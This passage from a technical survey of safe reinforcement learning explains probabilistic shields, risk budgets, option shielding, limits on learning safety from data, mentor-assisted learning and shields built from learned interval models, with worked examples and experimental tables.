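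The difficulty arises because a shield has information about only one path, while the limit concerns all the paths that could have occurred. When an agent in the left room reaches for the harmful button, the correct decision depends on what the same agent would have done in the right room, which its history does not reveal. If the shield could read the whole policy in advance, it could calculate the failure probability and would have to interfere only with C. The difficulty also disappears when the limit is zero, because a policy is then safe only if all its paths are safe, and a shield can check each path as it unfolds.

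### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the paths that did not occur. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It uses the choices it has observed to calculate the lowest total failure probability that the agent's policy could have, and it allows the next choice if that probability is within the limit. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths and calculates the highest total instead. If the calculated probability exceeds the limit, either shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

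If the agent that passes three points tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risk, its total failure probability will be between 0.145 and 0.2305, depending on what it does at the second point. With a limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield allows the coin toss, while the pessimistic shield blocks it.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, because the lowest possible total cannot exceed the true one. But it guarantees only that the choices on the observed path are consistent with some safe policy. In the room example it allows both harmful buttons, so policy C is still certain to fail. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the limit is met, but in the same example it blocks both harmful buttons and so interferes with policies A and B.

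In the ledge example with a limit of 0.05, the optimistic shield calculates a total failure probability of 0.02 for one crossing, 0.0396 for two and 0.0588 for three, so a robot that does not randomise may cross twice. The pessimistic shield never lets the robot cross. However many times the robot has turned back, it could still climb into the trap, so the highest possible total remains 1. An agent that runs for a long time can rarely keep this highest possible total within the limit, which may be why the pessimistic shield was overly cautious in the experiments too.

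Saturated shields lie between these extremes. A saturated shield keeps the probability of failure within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. In the room example, one such shield allows the harmful button on the left and blocks it on the right. Another does the opposite, and others allow it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. So the designer has to decide which safe policies matter most. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof gives no general method for finding one.

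The construction instead approaches saturation step by step. It begins with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed, each with the history that led up to it. For each entry, the algorithm calculates the highest failure probability of any policy the shield would allow with that entry added. It adds the entry if this probability is within the limit and skips it otherwise. In the room example, if the log begins with the harmful button on the left, the algorithm adds that choice and later rejects the harmful button on the right. The resulting shield therefore depends on the order of the log, and an unimportant early choice can use up so much of the allowed risk that the algorithm rejects a valuable later one.

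The algorithm can also extend the shield while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it added choices during an episode, it would allow the agent to press the harmful button in the left room when the coin put it there, and in the right room in an episode where the coin put it there instead. Each addition would look safe by itself, but with both in the shield the agent would always fail.

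Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four environments with 15 to about 87,000 states. The table gives results for agents that learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry shows the failure probability and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Environment | Limit | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log | Built between episodes | Without memory |
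|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0 (2%) |
| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79%) | 0.010 (79%) | 0.009 (79%) |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) | 0.160 (54%) | 0.054 (24%) |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) | 0.197 (73%) | 0 (16%) |

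The additive δ-shield was unpredictable. In the power management task it blocked nothing, and the agent failed 48 times as often as the limit allowed. In the larger drone task it happened to stay within the limit while allowing more choices than any shield with a guarantee. The constructed shields with memory stayed within the limit in every task and usually used most of the allowed failure probability. A shield without memory, which must allow the same actions whenever the agent is in the same state, did almost as well in power management but was nearly as strict as the classical shield in the corridor and drone tasks.

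Using memory can make a shield more restrictive when the agent behaves erratically. With an agent that chose at random in the smaller drone task, the shield with memory, built from a log of a million steps, allowed 72% of choices under a limit of 0.2, no more than the classical shield. The version without memory allowed 81%. A random agent rarely repeats a long history, so permissions tied to exact histories seldom apply. The constructed shields answered at least 700 queries per second and used at most 500 MB of memory. These comparisons count permitted choices, not reward, so they do not show how much better an agent would perform.

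### Making the risk budget part of the state

A designer can limit the total probability of failure by fixing a tolerance for each step in advance, as Goodall and Belardinelli do, but must then guess when the agent will need to take risks. If the designer spreads a total of 0.05 evenly over 500 steps, the ledge robot may risk only 0.0001 at each step, which is never enough for a crossing.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide when to spend. They add a number q to the state, the risk budget, which is the highest failure probability that the agent may still have from that point on. It starts at the overall limit p. Whenever the agent takes an action a in state s, it also has to name a budget q(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the combination if

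Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q  and  q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

where β(s′) is an upper bound on the least failure probability from s′. The first condition says that the average of the new budgets may not exceed the old one. The second prevents the agent from promising more safety than any policy can deliver. A failure state has β = 1, so the agent must reserve a budget of 1 for it, and this is how the agent pays for risk. If the agent picks its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its actions.

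The ledge robot with p = 0.05 has its whole budget when it first reaches the ledge. To hurry, it must set aside 0.02 × 1 for the fall, which leaves 0.03 to cover the 98% of cases in which it gets back to the base. Its new budget there is 0.03 / 0.98, or 0.0306. After a second crossing, the budget is 0.0106 / 0.98, or 0.0108. The shield blocks a third crossing because the robot needs a budget of at least 0.02 to enter the ledge. Two crossings carry a total risk of 0.0396 and three would carry 0.0588, so the shield allows as many crossings as the 0.05 bound permits.

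With γ = 0.9, a robot that crosses twice and then always turns back earns 9.2 from the base, about halfway between the 4.7 it would earn by never crossing and the 13.9 it would earn by always crossing. It can also use up the remaining budget by crossing a third time with probability 0.54, which brings its return to 9.9 and its total risk to exactly 0.05.

An agent can also allocate its budget where it is most useful. In the room example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 before the coin toss can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each.

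The safety theorem states that every memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP fails with probability at most p. The reason is short:

1. By the first condition, the expected budget never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most p.
2. An agent that has failed has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative. The expected budget is therefore at least the probability that the agent has already failed.
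3. So the probability of having failed by step n is at most p for every n, and the probability of ever failing is at most p too.

"Memoryless" here means that the choice depends only on the current state and budget. In the original MDP, the policy does have memory, since the budget tracks how much risk the agent has already taken. The policy needs this memory because a robot that crosses exactly twice behaves differently in the same corridor on its second and third trips.

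A second theorem guarantees that if β is exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP achieves at least as high a return as any policy that meets the limit in the original MDP. If β is only an upper bound, the return approaches this optimum as β approaches the exact values, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below p. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

Ordinary value iteration is unsuitable for computing β because it starts from zero and approaches the true risks from below. After three rounds, for example, it puts the risk in the trap at 0.875, when the true risk is 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, which approaches the true values from both sides. They also require every non-failure state s to have an action whose average β over its next states is at most β(s), which ensures that the agent always has at least one permitted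 action.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that a more general version of this shield, which also covers uncertain probabilities, admits all safe policies and no others. This result and the guarantees above are compatible with the impossibility theorem because the agent gives the shield more information. Before the coin toss, the agent declares budgets of 1 and 0 under policy A, and 0 and 1 under policy B. Policy C would need budgets of 1 and 1, which average to more than 0.5, so the shield rejects it before the coin lands.

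The drawback is that the agent must make these declarations. The shields of Heck and colleagues work with any agent that proposes actions, including one that is already trained. A risk-budget shield needs an agent that also divides its budget sensibly, so in practice the agent has to learn its task with the shield in place. Its state includes an extra continuous number, and each action includes one number for every possible next state, which can slow learning.

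Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined the shield with PPO and compared the combination with plain PPO and with the constrained algorithms CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The six environments included a video buffer, grid worlds with bombs or lava, and a Pac-Man game with one ghost and over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The limits on the failure probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.05.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment, and it reached or almost reached the maximum reward of 1 in all four grid worlds with bombs or lava. The two constrained algorithms appeared to learn the limit but earned clearly less. The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most environments, and much more slowly in the two where it had to cross a bridge or walk around the lava. Plain PPO went straight up the grid, a route that was too risky.

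The limit p on the probability of failure applies to each episode separately. With p = 0.05, an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes can fail about 50 times without breaking the guarantee. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any failure during training would have to apply one limit across all the episodes, which would allow very little risk in each.

The construction also requires exact knowledge of the safety-relevant probabilities, but not of the rewards. *ProSh* keeps the budget in the state but measures it with a learned safety critic.

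### Shielding whole skills

Drivers usually think about whether they can get to the next junction, not whether the next metre of road is safe. In reinforcement learning, a skill such as driving to the next junction is called an option. Each option has its own policy, which picks the individual actions, and a rule for when it ends. A higher-level policy chooses among the options.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, build a shield for options by extending an earlier one for single actions. The earlier shield comes from Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. It uses logical rules with probabilities to estimate how likely each action is to be safe. If there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability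 0.9, then accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. The shield does not block actions. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the action's safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of a = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ over a′ of P(safe | s, a′) · π(a′ | s)

Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state, according to the rules' definition of safety. But the rules typically cover only the next step or the next few. On the ledge, hurrying is safe for the next step with probability 0.98, while climbing is completely safe for the next step but fatal later. A one-step shield would therefore make the robot slightly more likely to climb.

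Ascari and colleagues instead score an option by multiplying the safety probabilities of all its steps and averaging the product over the ways the option might unfold. A trip over the ledge scores 1 × 1 × 0.98 = 0.98, and a trip to the corridor and back scores 1. The score satisfies a recursion:

C(s, o) = expected value of [ P(safe | s, a) · ( e(s′) + (1 − e(s′)) · C(s′, o) ) ]

where a is the action that option o takes in s, and e(s′) is the probability that the option ends on reaching s′. A critic learns C from observed transitions in much the same way as Q-learning learns action values, so the method needs no transition probabilities. It does need correct rules for the safety of single steps. The shield then reweights the options by their scores, just as the earlier shield reweights actions.

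The score equals the true probability of completing the option safely when each step is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. Otherwise, it can be wrong. For example, a robot survives two waits in the trap with probability 0.25, but if a fall ends the option, the score is 0.375 because the product has fewer factors for runs that end early.

Ascari and colleagues prove that, if every option ends within N steps, the recursion has exactly one solution, which repeated exact updates reach in at most N rounds. The recursion needs no discount factor, because an option that must end cannot stay forever in the safe loops that give undiscounted equations false solutions. The theorem does not limit the probability of failure. A robot that chooses the two trips equally often before reweighting still crosses the ledge on 49.5% of its trips afterward, so it is certain to fall eventually. The score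 also doesn't cover what happens after the option ends, so an option scored as perfectly safe may finish in a dead end.

In the experiments, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal in a city without hitting pedestrians. Each of its four options drove it to the next junction in one direction. On the smaller of two maps, the vehicle repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of carrying out the new one, so it could not always stop in time. Ascari and colleagues ran each method ten times for 500,000 steps. They tested one version of the critic trained beforehand and another that learned during the task.

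| Reduction in safety violations | Critic trained beforehand | Critic learned during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller map, compared with the single-action shield | 98% | 75% |
| Smaller map, compared with a constrained method using options | 99% | 80% |
| Larger map, compared with unshielded options | almost no violations | 87% |
| Larger map, compared with a constrained method using options | almost no violations | 83% |

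All the methods learned to reach the goal on the smaller map. On the larger map, the single-action shield also had few violations, but only because its agent never learned the task. The constrained method had about 770 violations per run on that map when Ascari and colleagues tuned it, so an 83% reduction would still leave over a hundred. Training the critic beforehand avoids most of these violations, but someone first has to collect the transitions it learns from. The tests also used error-free rules and sensors, and the designers supplied the options by hand.

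## What an agent can and cannot learn about safety from data

The shields in the previous section rely on known transition probabilities. An agent that must learn these probabilities from experience faces two limits that no algorithm can remove. It cannot learn whether an action is fatal without trying it, and no finite amount of data can show that the agent will stay safe forever. Both limits follow from a few premises, so an agent can avoid them only if a premise fails.

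### The untried action

Suppose the ledge robot has never climbed. In one version of its environment, climbing leads to the trap, as before. In another, climbing leads to a summit where the robot safely earns a reward of 10 at every step. The two versions are otherwise identical.

1. Until the robot first climbs, anything it might observe is equally likely in both versions.
2. The robot's choices depend only on its observations and its own random numbers. The probability q that it ever climbs is therefore the same in both versions.
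3. If climbing leads to the trap, the robot fails with probability at least q. If climbing leads to the summit, the robot misses the summit with probability 1 − q.

No value of q makes both probabilities small. A million safe laps between the base and the corridor don't help, because they are equally likely in both versions. To stay safe while it learns, the agent therefore needs information from outside its own trials.

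*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a version in which the agent can always decline to act. In each of T rounds, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Every situation it meets is at distance T from anything familiar. Committing always earns 1 in one environment and 1 − LT in the other, where L limits how fast the reward can change with distance. An agent that never commits loses T in the first environment, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. Averaged over the two environments, the expected loss is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2, so it grows at least in proportion to T whatever the agent does.

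Premise 1 fails if other observations carry information about the untried action. For example, Turchetta and colleagues' Mars rover assesses a slope using measurements from similar places nearby. An engineer's model or a person's advice also makes the premise fail.

The argument also no longer applies if failure is not permanent, because the agent can then try the action. Plaut and colleagues point out that most theoretical guarantees assume this in some form. Some require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and some reset it periodically. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from whatever state it has reached, so a robot in the trap counts as performing optimally because no action available there would do better.

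### The leaking loop

The other limit applies even to an agent that can try everything as often as it likes. For example, an agent might have only one state and one action, and at each step it fails with probability p and otherwise stays in that state.

1. If p = 0, the agent never fails. If p is above zero, it is certain to fail eventually, like the robot that keeps crossing the ledge. The probability of ever failing therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p exceeds 0.
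2. Whatever number of steps n the agent observes, some leaks are too small to show up. With p = 0.01/n, for example, the agent sees no failure at all with probability of at least 0.99.
3. A learner that correctly declares the loop safe when p = 0 will therefore almost always declare it safe when p = 0.01/n too. It is then as wrong as it could be, since the true probability of failure is 1.

More data only moves the undetectable values of p closer to zero. The ledge example has the same weakness, because adding the one-in-a-billion battery fault from the previous section would raise the minimum failure probability at the base from 0 to 1.

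The discounted failure cost behaves quite differently. The loop either leaks at the next step or starts again, so J = γ(p + (1 − p)J), which gives

J = pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The table uses γ = 0.99. Its last column gives the number of steps after which the agent has a 95% chance of having seen a failure.

| p | Probability of ever failing | J | Steps needed to see a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
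| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 3,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0098 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 300 |

J is continuous at p = 0. It changes by at most γ / (1 − γ) times any change in p, a factor of 99 when γ = 0.99, so a leak too small to detect has little effect on J. After 30,000 steps without a failure, the agent can rule out any p above 0.0001 with 95% confidence, and therefore any J above 0.01. The same data also limit the probability of failing within the next 100 steps to about 1%, but the probability of ever failing could still be 1.

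How much this matters depends on how long the system will run. A leak of one in a billion per step adds a risk of about 0.001% over 10,000 steps, which few designers would worry about. The difficulty is in guaranteeing safety for all time.

The possibility of a rare leak also affects which action the agent chooses. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adapts an example from earlier work in which the agent has two actions in the loop, and only one of them leaks. Until the agent sees a leak, it has no reason to prefer either action. If it keeps choosing the one that leaks, it fails with probability 1, although it could have stayed safe forever with the other. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that, for some temporal-logic rules, no algorithm has a PAC guarantee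 whose sample size depends only on the size of the MDP, the permitted error and the confidence. The designer has to supply another number that limits how rare a leak can be.

### A known recurrence time

Perez and colleagues use the ε-recurrence time, which measures how long a run must be to show its long-term behaviour. For a fixed policy, it is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of some recurrent class at least twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

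In the leaking loop with p = 0.000001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million steps. In the ledge example, T is about 450 steps, because a robot that crosses on every trip has a 95% chance of falling after 149 laps. A designer who knows T can therefore rule out policies that leak much more slowly than that, which are exactly the cases that made learning impossible.

If the policy is fixed, its long-run safety is simple to estimate. The designer runs it many times for T steps, checks which states each run ends up repeating, and calculates the fraction of runs whose repeated states are safe. With ε = 0.05, 738 runs put the estimate within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. Half of the 0.1 margin allows for runs that have not yet settled, and half for the limited number of runs.

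To find a good policy, their algorithm, ω-PAC, builds a model from data:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Once it has k samples of a pair, it treats the pair as known and uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities.
2. It assumes that every unknown pair leads straight to permanent success.
3. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs the policy for T steps from the starting state, and updates the counts.
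4. It stops when the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

For N states and K actions, the required number of samples per pair is

k = N²T² · ln(2NK/δ) / (2ε²)

rounded up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy then has a success probability within 6ε of the best possible. Perez and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm follows a policy more than 9ε below the best for only a limited number of steps. This number grows in proportion to N³KT³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors.

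These polynomials are large. For the ledge example with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, k is about 5 billion, and the guarantee still allows the policy to be 0.3 worse than the best. A robot that met this standard when learning about hurrying would fall about 100 million times. The optimism in step 2 increases the risk for a real machine because it leads the agent toward whatever it has not tried. The method is therefore suitable only for a simulator or a system that can restart after each failure.

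In practice, far fewer samples seem to be enough. Perez and colleagues tested a 12-state grid world with a trap and a recurrence time of 19, for which the formula requires about 71 million samples per pair. The algorithm took 40 minutes, and every run they observed ended with an optimal policy. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, small values of k usually worked too.

A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper limit on it from the smallest non-zero transition probability, but the limit is extremely loose. In the ledge example, where that probability is 0.02, the limit is over 11 billion steps, while the true value is about 450.

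### Upper and lower bounds for recurrence

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) nearly settles how much data an agent needs to learn constrained recurrence objectives. A recurrence objective asks the agent to visit a target set of states infinitely often. If failure is permanent and the target set contains every other state, the agent meets this objective only by never failing. A constraint can require the agent to also visit a second set infinitely often with at least a given probability. For example, a robot might maximize the probability that it keeps servicing its sites, subject to a probability of at least 0.9 that it keeps returning to its charger.

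Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Two numbers describe the difficulty of the MDP:

- B is an upper bound on the expected time before the agent enters a recurrent class, whichever deterministic memoryless policy it follows and wherever it starts.
- p is a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities of transitions inside maximal end components.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

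1/p + B/ε²

samples per state and action to come within ε of both the best objective and the constraint. It first treats every transition it has never seen as impossible and works out the end components of the resulting graph. It then merges each maximal end component into one state, which leaves the simpler problem of reaching the right ones. About 1/p samples reveal the transitions that hold the components together. A slow leak out of an apparent component shows up in B instead, since an agent that keeps using the leaking action takes a long time to leave. In the leaking loop with a leak of one in a million, B is a million.

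Avoiding failure, or reaching a permanent goal while avoiding it, therefore needs only about B/ε² samples per pair. In the ledge example B is 150, so with ε = 0.05 this is 60,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 5 billion for ω-PAC. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ω-PAC, which always starts its runs from the same state, while the newer method's simulator can start in any state.

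Wagner and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The term 1/p comes from a choice between two actions. One gives a 50% chance of visiting the target forever. The other leads to a place from which the agent returns to the target with some probability β at each attempt. This second action succeeds with certainty if β is above zero, however small, because the agent can keep trying, but it never succeeds if β = 0. The agent reaches recurrent behaviour within two steps in either case, so B cannot be used to tell these cases apart. Telling them apart requires samples, about 1/p of them if the designer knows that β is either zero or at least p. In this example, the event too rare to observe is a success rather than a failure.

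If the designer knows neither B nor p, the learner can rerun the algorithm on ever larger samples while raising its guess for B and lowering ε. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the resulting policies converge to the best achievable, but the designer never finds out when the policies are close enough.

Besides learning the transition probabilities, an agent may need memory to follow the best policy. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, an agent can wait safely in a state or leave it, and leaving leads to the goal or to failure with equal probability. The agent must avoid failure forever with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave with a total probability of 0.2, which gives a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure. A memoryless policy cannot achieve this, because any positive probability of leaving at each step makes the agent certain to leave eventually,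 and with zero probability it never leaves. Instead, the agent needs to choose randomly at the start, leaving with probability 0.2 and otherwise waiting forever, and remember its choice. Wagner and colleagues prove that one such initial choice between two memoryless policies, which may themselves randomise, is always enough for these problems.

### Learning from a limited number of failures

None of these sample bounds limits how often the learner fails. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that an agent without a model must fail sometimes, and they try to keep the number of failures finite. The agent receives a damage signal of 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Learning continues after damage, so the method suits a test rig or a fleet of cheap robots.

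The algorithm starts by assuming that every state-action pair is safe. It repeatedly picks a pair at random from those it still assumes are safe and observes one transition. It permanently marks the pair as unsafe if the transition causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. It never marks a safe pair by mistake, because a pair that has caused damage once can cause damage.

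Let ρ be a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, and let the lag L be the largest number of steps it may take for the damage from an unsafe action to show. For S states and A actions, the expected number of samples until the algorithm has marked every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA + 1)

This also limits the expected exposure, the number of times the agent uses an unsafe pair. Multiplying the bound by 1 + ln(1/δ) gives a sample size that suffices with probability 1 − δ. The algorithm can run without ρ, but the designer needs ρ to decide when to stop, as the leaking loop illustrates.

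In the ledge example, with L = 3, the bound is about 4,800 samples. The true average is about 210, most of them spent waiting for the robot to fall while hurrying. Only two samples end in damage, one from hurrying and one from waiting in the trap. Without further damage, the algorithm then marks climbing and going on, because both lead to states with no safe action left. Each damaging event marks a new pair, so the number of failures cannot exceed the number of pairs. The result is the same as the classical shield's, so it is just as strict.

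Castellano and colleagues relax this requirement for a simpler problem, a set of machines that each cause damage with a fixed probability. The agent has to discard every machine whose risk exceeds a limit. Since one accident no longer proves that a machine is over the limit, the agent keeps comparing how well the machine's record fits a risk at the limit and a risk somewhat below it. If the limit is 0.1, the lower risk is 0.05, and the agent tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a machine at or below the lower risk, it needs on average at most about 146 tries to discard an unsafe machine.

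In another simulation, a robot drove at constant speed around an obstacle in a walled square. After two million episodes of learning which actions were unsafe, a Q-learning agent restricted to the remaining actions reached its goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of its training. An ordinary Q-learning agent reached it in only 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and in 49 after 50,000. The restricted agent benefited from the two million earlier episodes, but what they taught about unsafe actions does not depend on the reward, so the agent could reuse it for another task in the same square.

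### Asking for help

If even one failure is too many, the agent can get the missing information from a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability, which the agent never observes, of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities is the overall chance of survival. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

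An agent with a mentor still has to know when to ask for advice. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would do in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Even an agent that can ask a mentor for help cannot avoid catastrophe in general if it asks on only a vanishing share of steps. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many small sections, and an independent coin toss determines the right action in each section. The agent never asks in most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, and that risk shrinks as the number of sections grows, but with a suitable number of sections the wrong guesses increase faster than the risk of each one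 shrinks. The agent's probability of catastrophe therefore approaches 1, although the mentor never causes one.

The agent therefore also needs to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too flexible. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of situations in which the class allows every combination of two possible actions. In addition, situations must not be too concentrated: no set of them may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw. (An alternative version allows an adversary to choose the situations but requires a stricter limit on the class.)

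The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random according to the weights. It asks the mentor on a small random share of steps and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked for this reason and the mentor took the proposed action. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check keeps each mistake from being costly. With n-dimensional situations, the regret is at most of order

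(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors and terms that do not depend on T.

This model covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues adds reward, in an MDP that may have infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. The comparison is now between the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each starts from the same state and goes its own way, so an agent in Hell no longer counts as successful. Local generalisation now applies to the transition probabilities. Under the same conditions on the policy class and the states, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow no faster than

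T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic factors and terms such as d, L and 1/σ. The proof uses the fact that the earlier kind of guarantee holds for all suitable payoff functions at once, including ones that score an action by its probability of leading into a particular set of states. The agent therefore visits nearly the same states as the mentor with nearly the same probabilities, and so earns nearly the same reward.

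Ignoring those other factors, the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, this term is about 3% when states have one dimension and 53% when they have ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear in high dimensions, and that the algorithm needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor crosses the ledge on every trip, the robot will learn to do the same.

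When no mentor is available, a safe way to do nothing can partly take their place. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm for an agent that can abstain in this way. It assumes that committing is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. Over T rounds, the agent always abstains beyond a distance of ln T. Closer in, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until its results show that committing there does harm. The total loss then grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of situations. The agent still makes harmful mistakes, but it can lose no more than about L · ln T on any one of them, or 14 for L = 1 and a million rounds. This works because enough later rewards can make up for any one loss. Liaw and Plaut note that their model leaves out traps the agent can never escape.

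## Shields computed from a learned model

If the transition probabilities are unknown, an agent can estimate them from recorded experience and compute a shield from the estimates. Errors in the estimates can make a dangerous action look safe, so recent methods calculate how large the errors could be and shield against the worst case.

### From recorded transitions to a shield

The procedure has five steps:

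1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. For every such transition, compute an interval that contains its true probability with a stated confidence.
3. Compute the risk of each action under the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow.
4. Block the actions whose risk is too high.
5. Collect more data with this shield in place, and repeat.

An MDP with intervals in place of exact probabilities is an interval MDP. (The more general robust MDP has some set of possible distributions for each action.) Step 3 is a form of value iteration that looks for the solution of

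β(s) = min over a, max over μ of [ Σ over s′ of μ(s′) · β(s′) ]

where μ is any distribution over next states that fits the intervals for action a in state s, and β is 1 in a failure state. To find the worst μ, the algorithm gives every next state the lower end of its interval and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. The table works through one action with three possible results.

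| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Most dangerous fit | Least dangerous fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Icy slope | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Flat ground | 0 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

An action's estimated risk might be 0.11 under the most dangerous fitted model and 0.03 under the least dangerous one. If the limit is 0.05, a cautious shield uses the higher estimate and blocks the action, although its true risk may well be within the limit.

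### The data cost of one action

Suppose an agent has taken an action n times without a failure. If the action fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure probability, and certifying a risk of at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials.

An action passes this test only if all 3,000 trials succeed. An action with a true risk of 0.001 passes only 5% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.0001 passes 74%. In practice, an action has to be much safer than the level being certified, or the agent needs more trials.

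Some methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which puts an estimated probability within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ after

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.8 million. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the Hoeffding margin is still 0.025, which is 25 times the simpler bound. The inequality has to hold for every probability, including that of a fair coin, whose results vary far more than those of an event that almost never happens.

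A whole model needs many intervals, and they must all be correct at once. With 100,000 intervals and 95% confidence overall, each interval can have only a 0.0000005 probability of being wrong. This raises the number of trials required from 3,000 to about 14,500 for every action in every state.

### Too loose or too poor

The main objection to learned shields is that they work poorly before all this data exists. At first, every interval runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so any action could be fatal and a worst-case shield permits none. A shield that uses the observed frequencies instead of the intervals permits many actions but protects poorly. A robot that has crossed the ledge 20 times has a 67% chance of not having fallen yet, in which case its estimated risk would be zero.

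Even a large dataset can leave the intervals too wide. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) built an interval MDP for a simulated satellite that photographs the Earth. They recorded 125,000 transitions for each mode of operation and divided the satellite's six-dimensional state into 51,450 regions. The intervals had to cover the learning error, random disturbances and the differences between states in the same region. In 20.4% of the regions, no action had a certified 95% chance of keeping the satellite safe for even two one-minute steps. The method could not certify any action for safety at all times. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the six state variables left out too much, such as the direction of the reaction wheels' spin.

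The shield protected the satellites much better than its certificate guaranteed. All 1,000 simulated satellites survived ten orbits of random actions with the two-step version, whereas all of them failed without it.

### Learned shields without error bounds

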